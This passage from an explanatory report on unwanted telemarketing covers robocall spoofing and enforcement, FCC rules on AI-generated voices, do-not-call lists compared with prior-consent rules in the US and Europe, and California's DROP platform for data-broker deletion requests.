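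Spoofing is possible because neither SS7, the signalling system that traditional phone companies use to set up calls, nor its internet equivalent has a built-in way to confirm the caller's number. SS7 dates from 1970, and its designers assumed that only trusted phone companies would connect to the network. US regulators have since required phone companies to authenticate numbers, with limited success so far.

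Robocallers do drop numbers from their lists when they benefit from doing so. After the honeypot switched from rejecting calls to answering them with a recorded warning, the number of calls fell sharply, sometimes to a tenth of what it had been. Only about a quarter of the recorded US calls contained any speech. Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that many callers use software to check whether a person has answered before playing their message, and give up on numbers where a machine picks up. Wasted time costs callers money, so they have a reason to skip such numbers. A do-not-call listing gives a non-compliant caller no such reason unless a penalty is likely.

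### Suing the callers

Between 2003 and 2025 the FTC filed 173 lawsuits against 570 companies and 449 individuals over billions of unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million, an average of about eight lawsuits and $18 million a year. Companies that downloaded the list paid $17.7 million in fees in the 2025 fiscal year, about as much as the FTC collected in an average year from the callers it sued.

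Telemarketers and scammers made about 31 billion robocalls in 2025, or 2.56 billion a month, so $18 million in FTC penalties comes to about 0.06 cents a call. For a caller who spends one cent on each call, that adds about 6% to the cost. This is only a rough estimate, because some of those calls were lawful and the FCC, the states and private individuals also take callers to court. In one sweep in 2023, more than 100 federal and state agencies brought over 180 actions, more than the FTC had filed alone in two decades.

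The average also combines callers the authorities can find with callers they can't. Citizens Disability, a company that offered help with disability benefits, agreed to pay $1 million, or at most ten cents a call, to settle FTC allegations that it had made tens of millions of illegal calls. Even a few cents a call can hurt a business that earns only cents from each one, but an operator who hides abroad pays nothing.

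The busiest 1% of caller numbers made 24.4% of the calls to the honeypot, and the busiest 10% made more than half. Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that enforcers could cut traffic substantially by going after the busiest callers.

One operator can display thousands of numbers, though, so each number does not necessarily represent a separate caller. To look for operators, the researchers grouped numbers that had called the same honeypot lines within 24 hours of each other. They then compared transcripts of what the callers said, on a scale where 1 means the same message. Messages within a US group scored 0.73 on average and messages from different groups scored 0.52, so many of the numbers seem to belong to shared campaigns. If so, there are fewer operators than numbers, and stopping one operator would stop calls from many numbers, but investigators would still have to identify the operators.

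### AI voices

Even with automatic dialling, operators still had to pay people to talk to anyone who responded, which was expensive. One scam recording in the honeypot collection told listeners that $499 had left their account for an Amazon subscription and invited them to press 1 to speak to an "executive", who had to be played by a person. An AI voice agent, a program that holds a phone conversation in a synthetic voice, could do that job instead, letting the operator run as many conversations at once as the computing budget allowed.

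The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent in advance, except in emergencies and a few exempt cases (ABA Banking Journal, *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls*, 2024). The FCC's headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling, since callers who have consent may use them. The FCC reasoned that the technology simulates a human voice, so the ruling seems to cover an agent that listens and replies as well as a recording.

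The do-not-call list has almost no effect on whether a sales call using an AI voice is legal. A company needs the recipient's written permission to make such a call, and that permission overrides a registration. Without it, the call is illegal even if the number is not on the list.

The registry doesn't cover political calls, and the consent rule is the main thing that keeps automated ones off cellphones. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political groups call cellphones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without consent. Its president argued that political speech deserves the same treatment as automated calls about package deliveries and bank accounts (Reuters, *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election*, 2026). The group also said the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages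 and make polls more accurate (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

Opponents pointed to the 2024 New Hampshire primary, where thousands of voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they not vote. Some laws against deceiving voters would still apply under the proposal, but an elections expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that it could weaken a major deterrent. When public comments closed in October 2026, a spokesperson said that the FCC had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). In the model, approving the proposal would have moved a whole class of calls into the exempt part just as they became very cheap to make.

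It is much less clear how many calls use AI voices. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, warns that criminals use them to make robocalls more convincing, but doesn't say how often. YouMail sorts robocalls by purpose, and Altwlkany and colleagues did not test whether the voices they recorded were synthetic. The FTC ran a competition for ways to detect cloned voices and named four winners in April 2024.

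The totals suggest that AI voices had not caused a surge in robocalls by mid-2026, since the 12 months to July had the lowest total in nearly four years. But a caller could use AI to make each call more persuasive without making more calls. Some people may also mistake a fluent AI agent for a human and report it as a live caller, though live-caller complaints rose by only 5% in 2025.

### Did lawful telemarketing stay down?

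Defenders of the registry reply that it was never meant to stop criminals. According to KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*, the list is for legitimate telemarketers, and scammers who already break the law may ignore it. On this view, lawful telemarketing fell after 2003 and has stayed down, and the calls people now complain about come from other callers.

The American polls of 2004 and the British trial give good support to the claim that it fell. The claim also makes sense, because checking the list costs far less than a fine for a company that the authorities can find.

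The evidence that lawful calling stayed down is weaker. Complaints about live callers fell 27% between 2021 and 2025, while the list grew by 14 million numbers. But robocall complaints fell by more than half over the same years, although robocalls don't seem to have declined. People may have grown tired of complaining, which would also have reduced complaints about live callers. The complaint data also start 18 years after the registry opened, so they can't show how far lawful calling initially dropped.

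The number of organisations using the list fell by 20% between 2021 and 2025. Telemarketing could have shrunk, or some firms could have stopped checking the list, switched to text messages, or started buying the details of people who had supposedly agreed to calls. Most of the fall came from organisations that took five or fewer area codes and paid nothing. The number that paid fell only from 2,000 to 1,834.

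The best evidence for the registry's defenders may be the fees that organisations pay for the list. More than 1,800 organisations paid a total of $17.7 million for it in 2025, and they probably intended to use it. That doesn't prove that they removed every registered number, but it suggests that a sizeable group of telemarketers still obeys the rules.

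## Choosing between an opt-out list and a rule of prior consent

An opt-out list and a rule of prior consent have much the same effect on people who state a preference. Someone who hates sales calls can join the list or, under a consent rule, refuse permission. The two differ for people who do nothing, whom companies may call under an opt-out list but not under a consent rule. How much the default matters therefore depends on how many people do nothing and who they are. AI imitations of a person's face or voice raise the same choice.

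### Who signs up

In *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?*, Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch matched phone numbers on the US registry, partly blanked out for privacy, to data about the places they came from. Sign-up rates were higher in areas with higher incomes and more education. They were lower in areas with more people of Latino origin and in areas with more households where nobody speaks English well. Internet access made no apparent difference.

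The study used county averages, which can mislead about individuals, but a survey of individuals found a similar pattern. When the registry opened, the polling firm Wirthlin Worldwide found that half of Americans, and 63% of people with household incomes above $60,000, meant to join. People aged 18 to 24 were the least likely to join, according to Chief Marketer's *Older and Wealthier Consumers Most Likely to Sign Up for DNC List*.

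Publicity increases registrations only a little. *Newspaper Reports and Consumer Choice*, a study of the same registry, estimates that 1% more news reports brought 0.018% more registrations, so doubling the coverage would have increased registrations by little more than 1%. Reports that gave the phone number and web address had a larger effect.

With time and an easy sign-up, an opt-out list can reach most consumers. Galexia's *Emerging Best Practice in Do Not Call Registers* (2009) reports that more than 75% of US consumers had registered at least one number by October 2008. In France, only 9% of people had joined the national list by 2024, although 97% said that sales calls annoyed them. Roughly nine out of ten annoyed people had not registered, so not registering doesn't show that someone doesn't mind the calls.

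### What the default changes

The example of the woman with 100 sales calls a month extends to a whole country. Without any rule, everyone in this imagined country would get 100 calls a month, 80 from callers who obey whatever the law requires and 20 from callers who obey nothing. There are no exemptions or mistakes, and callers don't redirect the calls they lose.

With 9% of people on an opt-out list, the average person still gets 20 + 0.91 × 80, or about 93 calls. With 75% on the list, the average is 40. If a consent rule replaces the list and people give enough permissions for obedient callers to make a tenth of their original calls, the average drops to 28 in both countries, a large improvement on 93 and a modest one on 40.

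If instead 20 calls come from callers who obey the law and 80 from those who don't, switching from an opt-out list to prior consent lowers the average from 98 calls to 82 in the country with 9% on the list. Prior consent helps most where few people have registered and most callers obey the law.

If the study of early US registrations described above is right, callers redirect some calls to people who haven't registered. This strengthens the case for prior consent, because a caller who obeys a consent rule can't do that. *Marketing Privacy* (2003), an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes telemarketing calls as perhaps the most frequent intrusion on people at home, and argues that telemarketers don't bear the full cost of calling because they don't compensate people for the interruption. A consent rule makes sellers pay to win permission before they interrupt anybody.

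The case for an opt-out list is that some people buy from sales calls and others make them for a living. French call centres employ between 29,000 and 40,000 people by one estimate, though not all of them sell. An established firm can ask its customers for permission to call, but an unknown seller cannot easily get permission from strangers. An opt-out list lets the unknown seller call anyone who hasn't objected.

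### France

France ran an opt-out list called Bloctel until 11 August 2026, when a rule of prior consent replaced it. Registrations rose from 3.7 million people in 2021 to 6.2 million in 2024, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (Lecamp, 2025), written by the MP who handled the bill in the National Assembly. Lecamp reads the growth as one sign that unwanted calls were increasing, though publicity could also explain it. Reports of abusive sales calls on the government's consumer website rose 9% between 2021 and 2022, to 47,624. In a 2023 survey, 72% of people said they got a sales call on their mobile at least once a week.

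Nearly half of the people on the list complained that they got as many sales calls as before, according to the text of an earlier bill in the Assemblée nationale. The others may have benefited somewhat.

Lecamp blames the callers as well as the low sign-up. Only 2,430 firms subscribed to Bloctel at the end of 2024, which he considers few. But about 9,400 organisations used the US list that year, in a country with five times as many people, so the French figure isn't low by comparison. His enforcement figures are stronger evidence. In 2023 nearly 60% of the 5,300 businesses that inspectors checked were breaking the rules, and the fines came to €4 million. That is an average of about €1,260 per offender, while the legal maximum for a company is €375,000. Inspectors presumably visit suspects first, so the 60% doesn't describe all telemarketers, but it shows that many callers whom the state could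 find were also ignoring the law.

The official reasons for the change were that Bloctel didn't work and that sales calls should follow the same rule as e-mails and text messages, which already required consent. Supporters in committee at the Assemblée nationale also objected to treating the absence of a refusal as agreement.

The first version of the bill would have created a third kind of system, a central list of people who *agree* to be called. Senators dropped it because European data-protection law requires consent to be specific, and a general list would cover every seller at once. The Senate's rapporteur also argued that nobody would join, so the list would put the whole trade out of business, including the firms that followed the rules. Parliament instead chose to require consent given to a particular company.

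Service Public's *Forbidden telephone canvassing* (2026), the government's guide to the new rule, explains what counts as consent to sales calls. The person must have taken a clear positive step, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The company must name the kind of goods it wants to call about and say how long the permission lasts, up to a year. It can't renew the permission by default, and the person can withdraw it by saying so. In a dispute, the company must prove it had consent, and a contract that results from an illegal call is void. Companies may still call their own customers about a current contract, and publishers may still sell newspaper and magazine subscriptions by phone.

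### The Netherlands

The Dutch made the change five years earlier, so their experience shows more about what happens afterwards. Their Bel-me-niet Register ("don't-call-me register") opened in October 2009. It held 9,471,066 numbers at the end of 2018, so low registration can't have been the main problem. That figure comes from *Vragen van het lid Bruins* (Bruins and Keijzer, 2019), a junior minister's answers to an MP who had asked why registered people still got calls.

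The government gave five reasons for the change in Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the memorandum that accompanied the bill:

1. People did not want the calls, as the number of registrations and two surveys showed.
2. People now carry their phones everywhere, and a call demands a reaction at once, while an e-mail can wait. Yet the law protected them better against e-mail.
3. A firm could go on calling a former customer indefinitely, even one who was on the register.
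4. People didn't know that they had to object to such a firm directly. Many registered again instead. Between 2015 and mid-2017 only about 25% of sign-ups were for numbers not already on the list.
5. The regulator had trouble proving violations. Courts required it to show that a call had actually connected and that the caller had spoken to the subscriber.

The fourth reason, which is also a warning about opt-out lists in general, is that three out of four sign-ups did nothing for the people who made them, because an exemption allowed the calls. The Netherlands could choose its own default for calls made by people because a 2002 European directive leaves that decision to each country, while requiring prior consent for e-mail and for calls made by machines without human involvement.

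Since 1 July 2021 a company, charity or campaign group has needed permission or a customer relationship to call, and must prove that it has one. The first official review came sixteen months later, in Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), a letter to parliament. Complaints had fallen slightly, but the minister thought it too early to draw conclusions from them. Almost nine in ten consumers found sales calls annoying, the same as before. That question can't detect a change in the number of calls, because a person who gets one call a month may dislike it as much as someone who gets ten.

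The clearest effect was on the callers. The roughly 70 organisations that answered the ministry's survey reported a steep drop in the number of people they could call. Charities and companies also gained fewer new donors and customers. The rule evidently constrained organisations that meant to obey it.

ACM, the Dutch consumer regulator, was less satisfied, and complained a year after the change that firms still couldn't adequately prove consent. Nearly four years after the change, ACM (2025) still listed telemarketing among the five subjects people reported most, and said energy suppliers and telecom companies generated the most reports.

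Parliament responded by removing the customer exemption from 1 July 2026. ICTRecht's *End of the soft opt-in*, a legal consultancy's guide, reports that the minister's reason was the rising number of complaints, particularly about energy contracts. Yet officials didn't know whether the exemption was causing the complaints. When MPs had earlier proposed a ban for the energy sector alone, the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering warned that it couldn't predict the effect, because it couldn't tell complaints about calls to customers from complaints about calls made with consent. Charities, charity lotteries and publishers kept the exemption.

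### Italy, Spain and Germany

Italy kept its opt-out register and strengthened it. The register originally covered landline numbers in public directories, and since July 2022 it has also accepted mobile numbers. Registering also cancels most earlier permissions, apart from those tied to a current or very recent contract. This is useful because a single registration can cancel permissions people gave by ticking boxes they have since forgotten. Registering doesn't stop callers who ignore the register, and Italy has since turned to filters in the phone network to block them.

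Spain combines the two systems. Since June 2023 its telecommunications law has given people the right not to receive unsolicited sales calls unless they consented or the caller has another legal ground, such as a recent purchase. The country's opt-out list, the Robinson list, still operates alongside that right.

Germany has long required express consent for sales calls to consumers, and since October 2021 callers have had to document that consent and keep the record for five years. The country's network regulator still receives tens of thousands of complaints about unwanted sales calls in a typical year, so even a well-established consent rule doesn't end such calls.

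### Consent for sale

A consent rule makes permission to call more valuable, along with any method of collecting it, because telemarketers can reach far fewer people without it. In the Netherlands, companies were "racing to obtain consent" just before the customer exemption ended, according to ACM's *Stricter telemarketing rules in effect starting July 1*. This was legal, and companies could still call a customer who had agreed without much thought.

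Lead sellers collect people's details and sell them to others on a large scale. In its 2026 presentation to the industry, *Toezicht op telemarketing*, the Dutch regulator ACM mentions social media and prize draws as places where firms gather consent, and insists that people must understand they are agreeing to phone calls. ACM also saw more "shopping" among intermediaries and call centres. In France, an MP warned in a question to the Assemblée nationale that companies could bury consent in a form or in the creation of an account.

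The harm is greater when ticking one box gives consent to many companies, as on the American consent farms described earlier. If a woman enters a prize draw whose small print names 40 partners, and each calls her three times, she gets 120 calls. The FCC tried to prevent this in December 2023 by requiring separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in January 2025, before it took effect.

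A law can limit the damage by making each permission narrow, short and provable. The French rule limits consent to one year and requires the company to name the goods. The Dutch regulator requires a business to verify the consent before the sales conversation, for example by text message or e-mail. It also holds the company that ends up with the contract responsible for everyone in the chain, including the lead seller and the call centre. The telecom company VodafoneZiggo accepted that responsibility in a formal commitment to the regulator (ACM's *VodafoneZiggo acknowledges responsibility for the entire chain of telemarketing activities* (2025)). Holding the final seller responsible is probably the most effective of these measures, because an energy supplier can't use a false phone number to hide its identity once it sends the bill.

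### Did prior consent stop the callers who ignored the list?

There is no good evidence that France's rule of prior consent reduced unwanted sales calls. In its first month, people filed 16,000 reports of such calls, double the previous average, according to Chekiri's *16 000 signalements en un mois* (2026). Yaktu's *Démarchage téléphonique* (2026), an AI-assisted news digest, gives 43,000 reports for August and September together. The two counts may not cover the same websites.

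The consumer-protection agency, the DGCCRF, rightly cautioned that more reports don't necessarily mean more calls. Reports could have doubled while calls fell, because news coverage had made the ban widely known and many more people had an obvious grievance. Before August, someone who wasn't on Bloctel had little reason to report an ordinary sales call.

Chekiri also describes a man in Rouen who logged his calls in a spreadsheet. He had none for the first few days, then 49 in less than three weeks. He says they resumed on 15 August, a Saturday and a public holiday. French law already banned sales calls on such days, so some of his callers were probably breaking the old rules as well as the new one. One person's log can't show a national trend, but unlike the official figures, it is a count of calls.

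Three months after the change, French senators worried that calls were continuing (Loupia 2026, in *Démarchage téléphonique*). At the end of November, the MP Delphine Batho asked for more inspectors, heavier penalties and technical means to disable the numbers telemarketers use (Musset 2026, in *Démarchage téléphonique*).

Recorded sales messages are more informative, because both Europe and the United States have long required consent for them. Callers kept sending them anyway, as the British trial and the American robocall figures showed. A caller who won't check an opt-out list has no more reason to ask for consent.

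A rule of prior consent can increase the risk for callers within regulators' reach, because the caller must prove consent and an investigator no longer has to find out whether a number was registered. Loupia describes a company in south-western France that paid €75 for each of 3,377 calls, about €253,000 in total, for selling energy renovation, a sector where France had already banned sales calls. That is far more than a call could earn on average. Penalties of that size would deter almost anyone who expected to be caught, but the chance of being caught is the weak point, as it is with an opt-out list.

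The rule that contracts from illegal calls are void reduces what a successful call earns, even if no inspector investigates, provided that customers know they can refuse to pay. It should discourage firms that sell real contracts, but it does nothing against fraudsters who take the money during the call.

### Lists for post

Post is the one channel where voluntary opt-out lists have lasted for decades without large numbers of senders ignoring them. The industry runs most of the lists. In Britain the direct-marketing trade association runs the Mailing Preference Service, and in the United States an advertisers' association runs DMAchoice, which charges people a small fee. The German list described earlier binds only members of its trade association. These lists cover letters addressed to a named person, and generally don't stop mail from companies the person already deals with.

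Leaflets without a name need a different remedy because there is no record to remove. Residents can put a "no advertising" sticker on the letterbox, where the person delivering leaflets will see it. This requires no register, data-sharing or monthly updates, and residents can easily see whether someone has ignored the sticker. Stickers can also reverse the default, as in some Dutch cities, where distributors may deliver leaflets only to homes with a "yes/yes" sticker. In 2019 the MP Bruins suggested a phone register on the same principle, but the government replied that its planned consent rule made such a register unnecessary.

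No one appears to have tested a mail opt-out list in the way Ipsos MORI tested the British phone list. Claims that such a list removes most advertising mail are therefore open to the same objections as the American polls of 2004, and the case for these lists depends mainly on how they ought to work.

The usual explanation for the survival of mail opt-out lists is that postage keeps senders few and easy to identify. The earlier formula shows how cost could also give senders their own reason to honour the lists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a letter costs 60 cents to print and post, and that one recipient in 100 buys something that earns €90. Each letter brings in 90 cents on average, a profit of 30 cents. If people on the opt-out list are half as likely to buy, a letter to one of them brings in 45 cents and loses money. The sender would therefore remove them even without the threat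 of punishment.

If a recorded phone message costs one cent and brings in an average of 20, calling registered people who are half as likely to buy still brings in ten cents per message, so the caller keeps dialling. Senders have their own financial reason to use the list only when the channel is expensive.

The history of phone calls fits this explanation. Do-not-call lists seem to have worked well when a person had to dial each number, and robocalls multiplied as internet calling became cheap. But penalties also deterred the firms that made live calls, so this history isn't enough to separate the two causes.

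Leaflets cost only a few cents each to deliver, yet a distributor has good reason to respect a sticker refusing them, because the leaflet carries the shop's name and the resident knows whom to complain to. Being easy to identify may therefore matter as much as the price of postage. Neither factor forces anyone to obey, though. A German company outside the trade association can mail people on the association's list without breaking the list's rules, and will do so whenever those people are still profitable customers.

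## Making data brokers delete: one-by-one requests and California's central platform

Opt-out lists for postal mail have lasted partly because the senders are easy to identify. Data brokers are much harder to identify, so someone who wants her records deleted has to find out which companies exist and then ask each one, usually without knowing whether it holds anything about her. California opened DROP, its central deletion platform, in January 2026, and brokers had to start acting on requests that August.

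### Asking one broker at a time

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, lets Californians ask a company what data it holds about them and tell it to delete that data or stop selling it. A company that receives a deletion request must check who is asking and report the outcome within 45 days. If the person only wants the company to stop selling their data, it has 15 business days to comply and may not demand proof of identity.

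Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Without Remedy*, an audit of California's data brokers, that the deletion right covers only data a company collected from the person herself. Brokers mostly get their data elsewhere, so the right does not cover most of what they hold.

California also makes brokers register every year and publishes the list, so people can find out whom to ask. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have used it to test the process twice. In the first test, a researcher used their own name to ask brokers what data they held on them. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 195 of the 454 brokers they managed to contact, or 43%, never answered. Most of the others said they held nothing, and only 22 sent any data. To check the researcher's identity, 45 brokers asked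 for sensitive details such as a Social Security number, a government ID or a selfie. Of the six that asked for a full Social Security number, four never responded.

In late 2025, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues ran the second test, described in *Let My Data Go* (2026). They sent 322 deletion requests in the name of one invented person and 358 opt-outs in the name of another. Only 97 brokers (30%) reported the result of the deletion request. The student who sent the deletion requests needed about 25 hours, or 4.6 minutes per broker. At that speed, asking 650 brokers would take about 50 hours, and a broker could buy the person's data again the next month.

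The 70% figure probably makes brokers look worse than they are. Many may have treated the confirmation page after an online form as their answer, and some may have spotted a fake request and ignored it. Because neither person existed, the test could show whether brokers answered but not whether they deleted data. About eight brokers nevertheless replied that they had deleted the invented person's data. Three brokers began sending marketing e-mails to the addresses used in the requests, and one sent a sample of its records containing information about real people.

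Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the request pages of 250 of the 522 brokers registered in 2025 and weighted the results to represent all of them. They estimate that 43% of brokers did not offer a way to exercise every right under the law, 37% demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it, and 10% had broken links or dead contact details. One opt-out form required visitors to solve eight consecutive CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots).

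Brokers that publish their own statistics report much better results, fulfilling more than 80% of deletion requests. But only 9% of brokers published everything the law requires. When the researchers compared the figures on brokers' websites with those the brokers had given the state for the same year, only 27 of 457 matched exactly. This matters for DROP because it also relies on brokers to report what they did.

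Some brokers also made their deletion pages hard to find. Reporters from the news organisations The Markup and CalMatters found code on 35 brokers' websites that hid these pages from Google's search results, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026). Much of that code has since disappeared, according to The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026).

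### Paying a company to ask

Removal services such as DeleteMe and Incogni send the requests for a fee, typically $20 to $300 a year. For *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), 71 people each used one of four services for 30 days. (PII is personally identifiable information.) The services removed 48.2% of the records they found, according to the progress data in the participants' accounts. But the participants recognised only 41.1% of the records as about themselves.

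If a service removes the customer's records and other people's at the same rate, it removes about 48 of every 100 records it finds. Only 20 of those are about the customer, and the remaining 28 are about other people, perhaps with the same name. More than three-quarters of the participants were students, who may have fewer records than older people, so the figures may differ for other customers.

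Paying for a longer list of brokers didn't help in this study. Kanary, which claimed to cover the most brokers of the four services (317), found the fewest records, an average of 14.6 per person. Customers also have to give their personal details to another company.

### How DROP works

DROP comes from the Delete Act, a 2023 California law. The law closes the gap in the older deletion right by requiring brokers to delete data regardless of its source, unless an exemption applies. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, runs the platform.

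Suppose a woman in Fresno signs up on 20 September 2026. She first uses another state agency's identity service to prove that she lives in California, and DROP stores only the fact that she passed. She then enters her name, date of birth, ZIP code, e-mail address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising ID, her internet-connected television's ID and her car's identification number, since some brokers file people under their devices and vehicles. CalPrivacy says the process takes less than ten minutes.

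DROP immediately applies hashing to what she enters, which turns an identifier into a fixed code that can be compared with other codes but not directly read back, although someone can uncover a phone number by hashing every possible one. Brokers then download the codes. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* describes six lists:

1. first name, last name, date of birth and ZIP code together
2. e-mail address
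3. phone number
4. mobile advertising ID
5. first name, last name and vehicle identification number together
6. connected TV ID

A broker must download every list that could match its records, but it can skip a list that would match exactly the same people as another. It must download the lists at least once every 45 days and then has up to 45 days to process the requests and report back. If a broker downloaded its lists on 15 September, five days before the woman signed up, it may wait until 30 October to download them again and until 14 December to report on her request. That is 85 days after she signed up, which is why CalPrivacy tells people that results can take up to 90 days.

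To find her, the broker converts its own records to DROP's format, in lowercase and without special characters, then hashes them and looks for identical codes. A single different letter gives a different code. If the broker has her as "Liz" and she signed up as "Elizabeth", it won't find her through the first list, but it will through the second if the e-mail address is the same. If she has changed her e-mail address, phone number and ZIP code since the broker collected its data, the broker may miss her.

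When a code matches one person, the broker must delete all non-exempt data it holds about that person, including inferences such as estimated income, and tell its contractors to do the same. When a code matches several people, the broker keeps the records but must stop selling or sharing the data of all of them. For example, if a woman signs up with a phone number she shares with her husband, the broker must stop selling his data too, even if he hasn't signed up.

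The request does not expire. Brokers must keep whatever identifiers they need to recognise the person who made it and check new data against them before selling it, even if they had no record of her at first. If a broker reports in October that it found nothing and then buys her details in March, it must delete them and change its report. Without this suppression, deletion would cover only the data a broker already held, and a person would have to ask again whenever it bought a new batch.

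Even after a deletion request, brokers can keep information that the person gave them directly and information from public records. Separate privacy laws cover some other data, such as certain health information. The public-records exemption could matter a great deal to someone hiding from a stalker, because a broker may be able to keep selling a home address it took from a government record. A man suspected of shooting people in Minnesota in 2025 allegedly used data-broker sites to find his targets' addresses, according to the 2026 Irvine paper.

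DROP accepts only current California residents, so someone who has moved to Nevada can't sign up, even though brokers may still hold records from her time in California. It has no provision for people who have died. A child needs a parent, guardian or other authorised agent to make the request.

### One person's 650 results

After signing up, a person can use a code called a DROP ID to see what each broker reported. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) defines five possible statuses. The numbers below are invented for the woman in Fresno.

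| Status | Brokers | What it means for her |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | 130 | The broker matched her and reports deleting everything that isn't exempt |
| Record exempted | 50 | The broker matched her but the law lets it keep the data |
| Record opted out of sale | 20 | Her identifier matched several people, so the broker may keep the data but not sell or share it |
| Record not found | 350 | The broker has nothing about her, or failed to match what it has |
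| Pending | 100 | The broker hasn't processed her request yet |

If the reports are true, 200 brokers matched her and 130 of them, or 65%, deleted data. Now suppose that 35 of the 350 brokers that found nothing have data about her under an e-mail address she no longer uses. Then 235 brokers held data about her and 55% deleted it. She can fix this by adding the old address to her request, and the 35 should find her when they next process their lists.

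"Record not found" is the hardest status to interpret. It can mean that the broker never had a person's data, filed it under details she didn't enter, or didn't search properly. "Record deleted" doesn't always mean that everything was deleted, since the broker may have kept exempt information. A person worried about a particular website should check it directly, because her address may still be on sale there even after a total of 130 deletions.

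### How many people use it

More than 242,000 Californians had signed up by spring 2026, according to the law firm Robinson+Cole's newsletter *A Compliance Wave is Coming* (2026). The total passed 325,000 by 10 July and 550,000 by the beginning of October. Sign-ups therefore came faster after July, around the time brokers started deleting data, than in the first half of the year.

Only about 1.8% of California's roughly 30 million adults had signed up. France's abandoned do-not-call list had reached 9%. If DROP kept adding 80,000 people a month, roughly its pace from July to October, it would take about 15 years to reach half of today's adults.

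For people who join, DROP replaces about 50 hours of requests with ten minutes. But it is an opt-out system, and so few people have joined that a broker with a file on every adult in California would have to delete fewer than one in 50 of those files. The choice between an opt-out list and prior consent therefore matters at least as much for data brokers as it does for phone calls.

The number of registered brokers has also grown, from 522 in 2025 to 581 in June 2026 (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026), then the highest since the list began in 2020, and to more than 650 by October. Some of the growth probably comes from enforcement. There are fewer separate businesses than registrations because some companies register more than once. The first Irvine test found 50 duplicates among 543 entries.

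### Did 100 brokers really delete most people's data?

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that 99% of consumers had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. If this is right, DROP did far more in its first weeks than most people could do by hand.

The page gives the period as the "first three months" since processing began on 1 August, but it is dated 6 October, so the figures can cover little more than two months. *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that a broker reports results only from its second download. The law allowed a broker to wait until mid-September to download its first lists, and then until the end of October to report on them. So the share of people with 100 or more deletions may well have risen since then. CalPrivacy also doesn't say whether the 70% is a share of everyone who signed up or only of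 people whose requests brokers had processed.

The figure is surprisingly high compared with the first Irvine test, in which only 22 brokers sent the researcher any data. Part of the difference arises because 43% of the brokers in that test did not respond, and some of them may have held data. The test also covered only one person, who had lived in California only since 2021. The matching rules also differ. Before a broker releases someone's data, it has to match at least three details that the person supplied, and the person has to sign a declaration. For DROP, one matching e-mail address is enough, so brokers should find more people.

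Brokers could also be reporting deletions that never happened, as about 2.5% of them did in the second Irvine test. If 2.5% of 650 brokers did that for every DROP user, each user would have about 16 false deletions, far too few to explain totals above 100. A broker that wants to keep selling someone's data could also lie more easily by reporting "record not found", which would make CalPrivacy's figure too low.

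The claim that at least 100 brokers reported a deletion for most users is therefore plausible. It is weaker evidence of how well DROP works than it seems, because CalPrivacy counted the brokers that deleted something, not the data that remained. The FAQ doesn't give the number of results that were exempt, not found or pending. A person with 100 deletions would count as a success whether 20 or 300 other records were left untouched. Deletion by a broker also doesn't remove the data from customers who already bought it, and nobody has measured whether DROP users get fewer spam calls.

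### Checking the brokers' reports

Starting in 2028, brokers must undergo an independent audit every three years, and CalPrivacy can ask to see the reports. According to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), the agency planned to review brokers' activity and results from the first 90 days, but that review would start from what the brokers themselves had reported. In mid-November 2026, van Kempen and colleagues described DROP's efficacy as unknown.

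The most promising independent test is a project of The Markup and CalMatters. According to The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), reporters are comparing brokers' answers to access requests that they asked Californians to send to some of the largest brokers before August and again after the deadline. The project rightly tests what data the brokers hold, and it uses real people. Researchers can't easily use invented people, who can't prove that they live in California.

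A control group like the one in the British do-not-call trial would make the comparison much stronger, because brokers also discard old records for their own reasons and some may stop answering access requests. The reporters could randomly choose who signs up at once and who waits six months.

Even then, a dishonest broker could tell both groups that it holds nothing. Buying the volunteers' profiles from the broker would get around that, because a broker can't hide a record from a customer without losing the sale. Earlier researchers did something similar with 20 people-search websites, comparing the sites' answers to access requests with reports they had bought.

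### Brokers that stay off the list

DROP reaches only registered brokers. Of the brokers that the ten removal services in He and colleagues' study claimed to cover, 71.7% weren't registered in any of the four states that then had registries. Some may not have been legally required to register, because the services may use "data broker" more loosely than the statutes do, and a company with little or no Californian data may have no duty to register in California. Still, the figure suggests that DROP doesn't cover many of the sites that hold people's details.

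Some companies stay off the list because they don't think of themselves as brokers. Fenwick's *Don’t DROP the Ball on Upcoming Changes to the California Delete Act* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, describes firms that claim to "share" data for targeted advertising without "selling" it, and warns that regulators have treated such sharing as a sale. Others register but are hard to recognise because they use trade names or websites that don't appear in their registration. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found pairs of apparently unrelated brokers with identical privacy policies, and suspect that some operators use several companies to make deletion harder.

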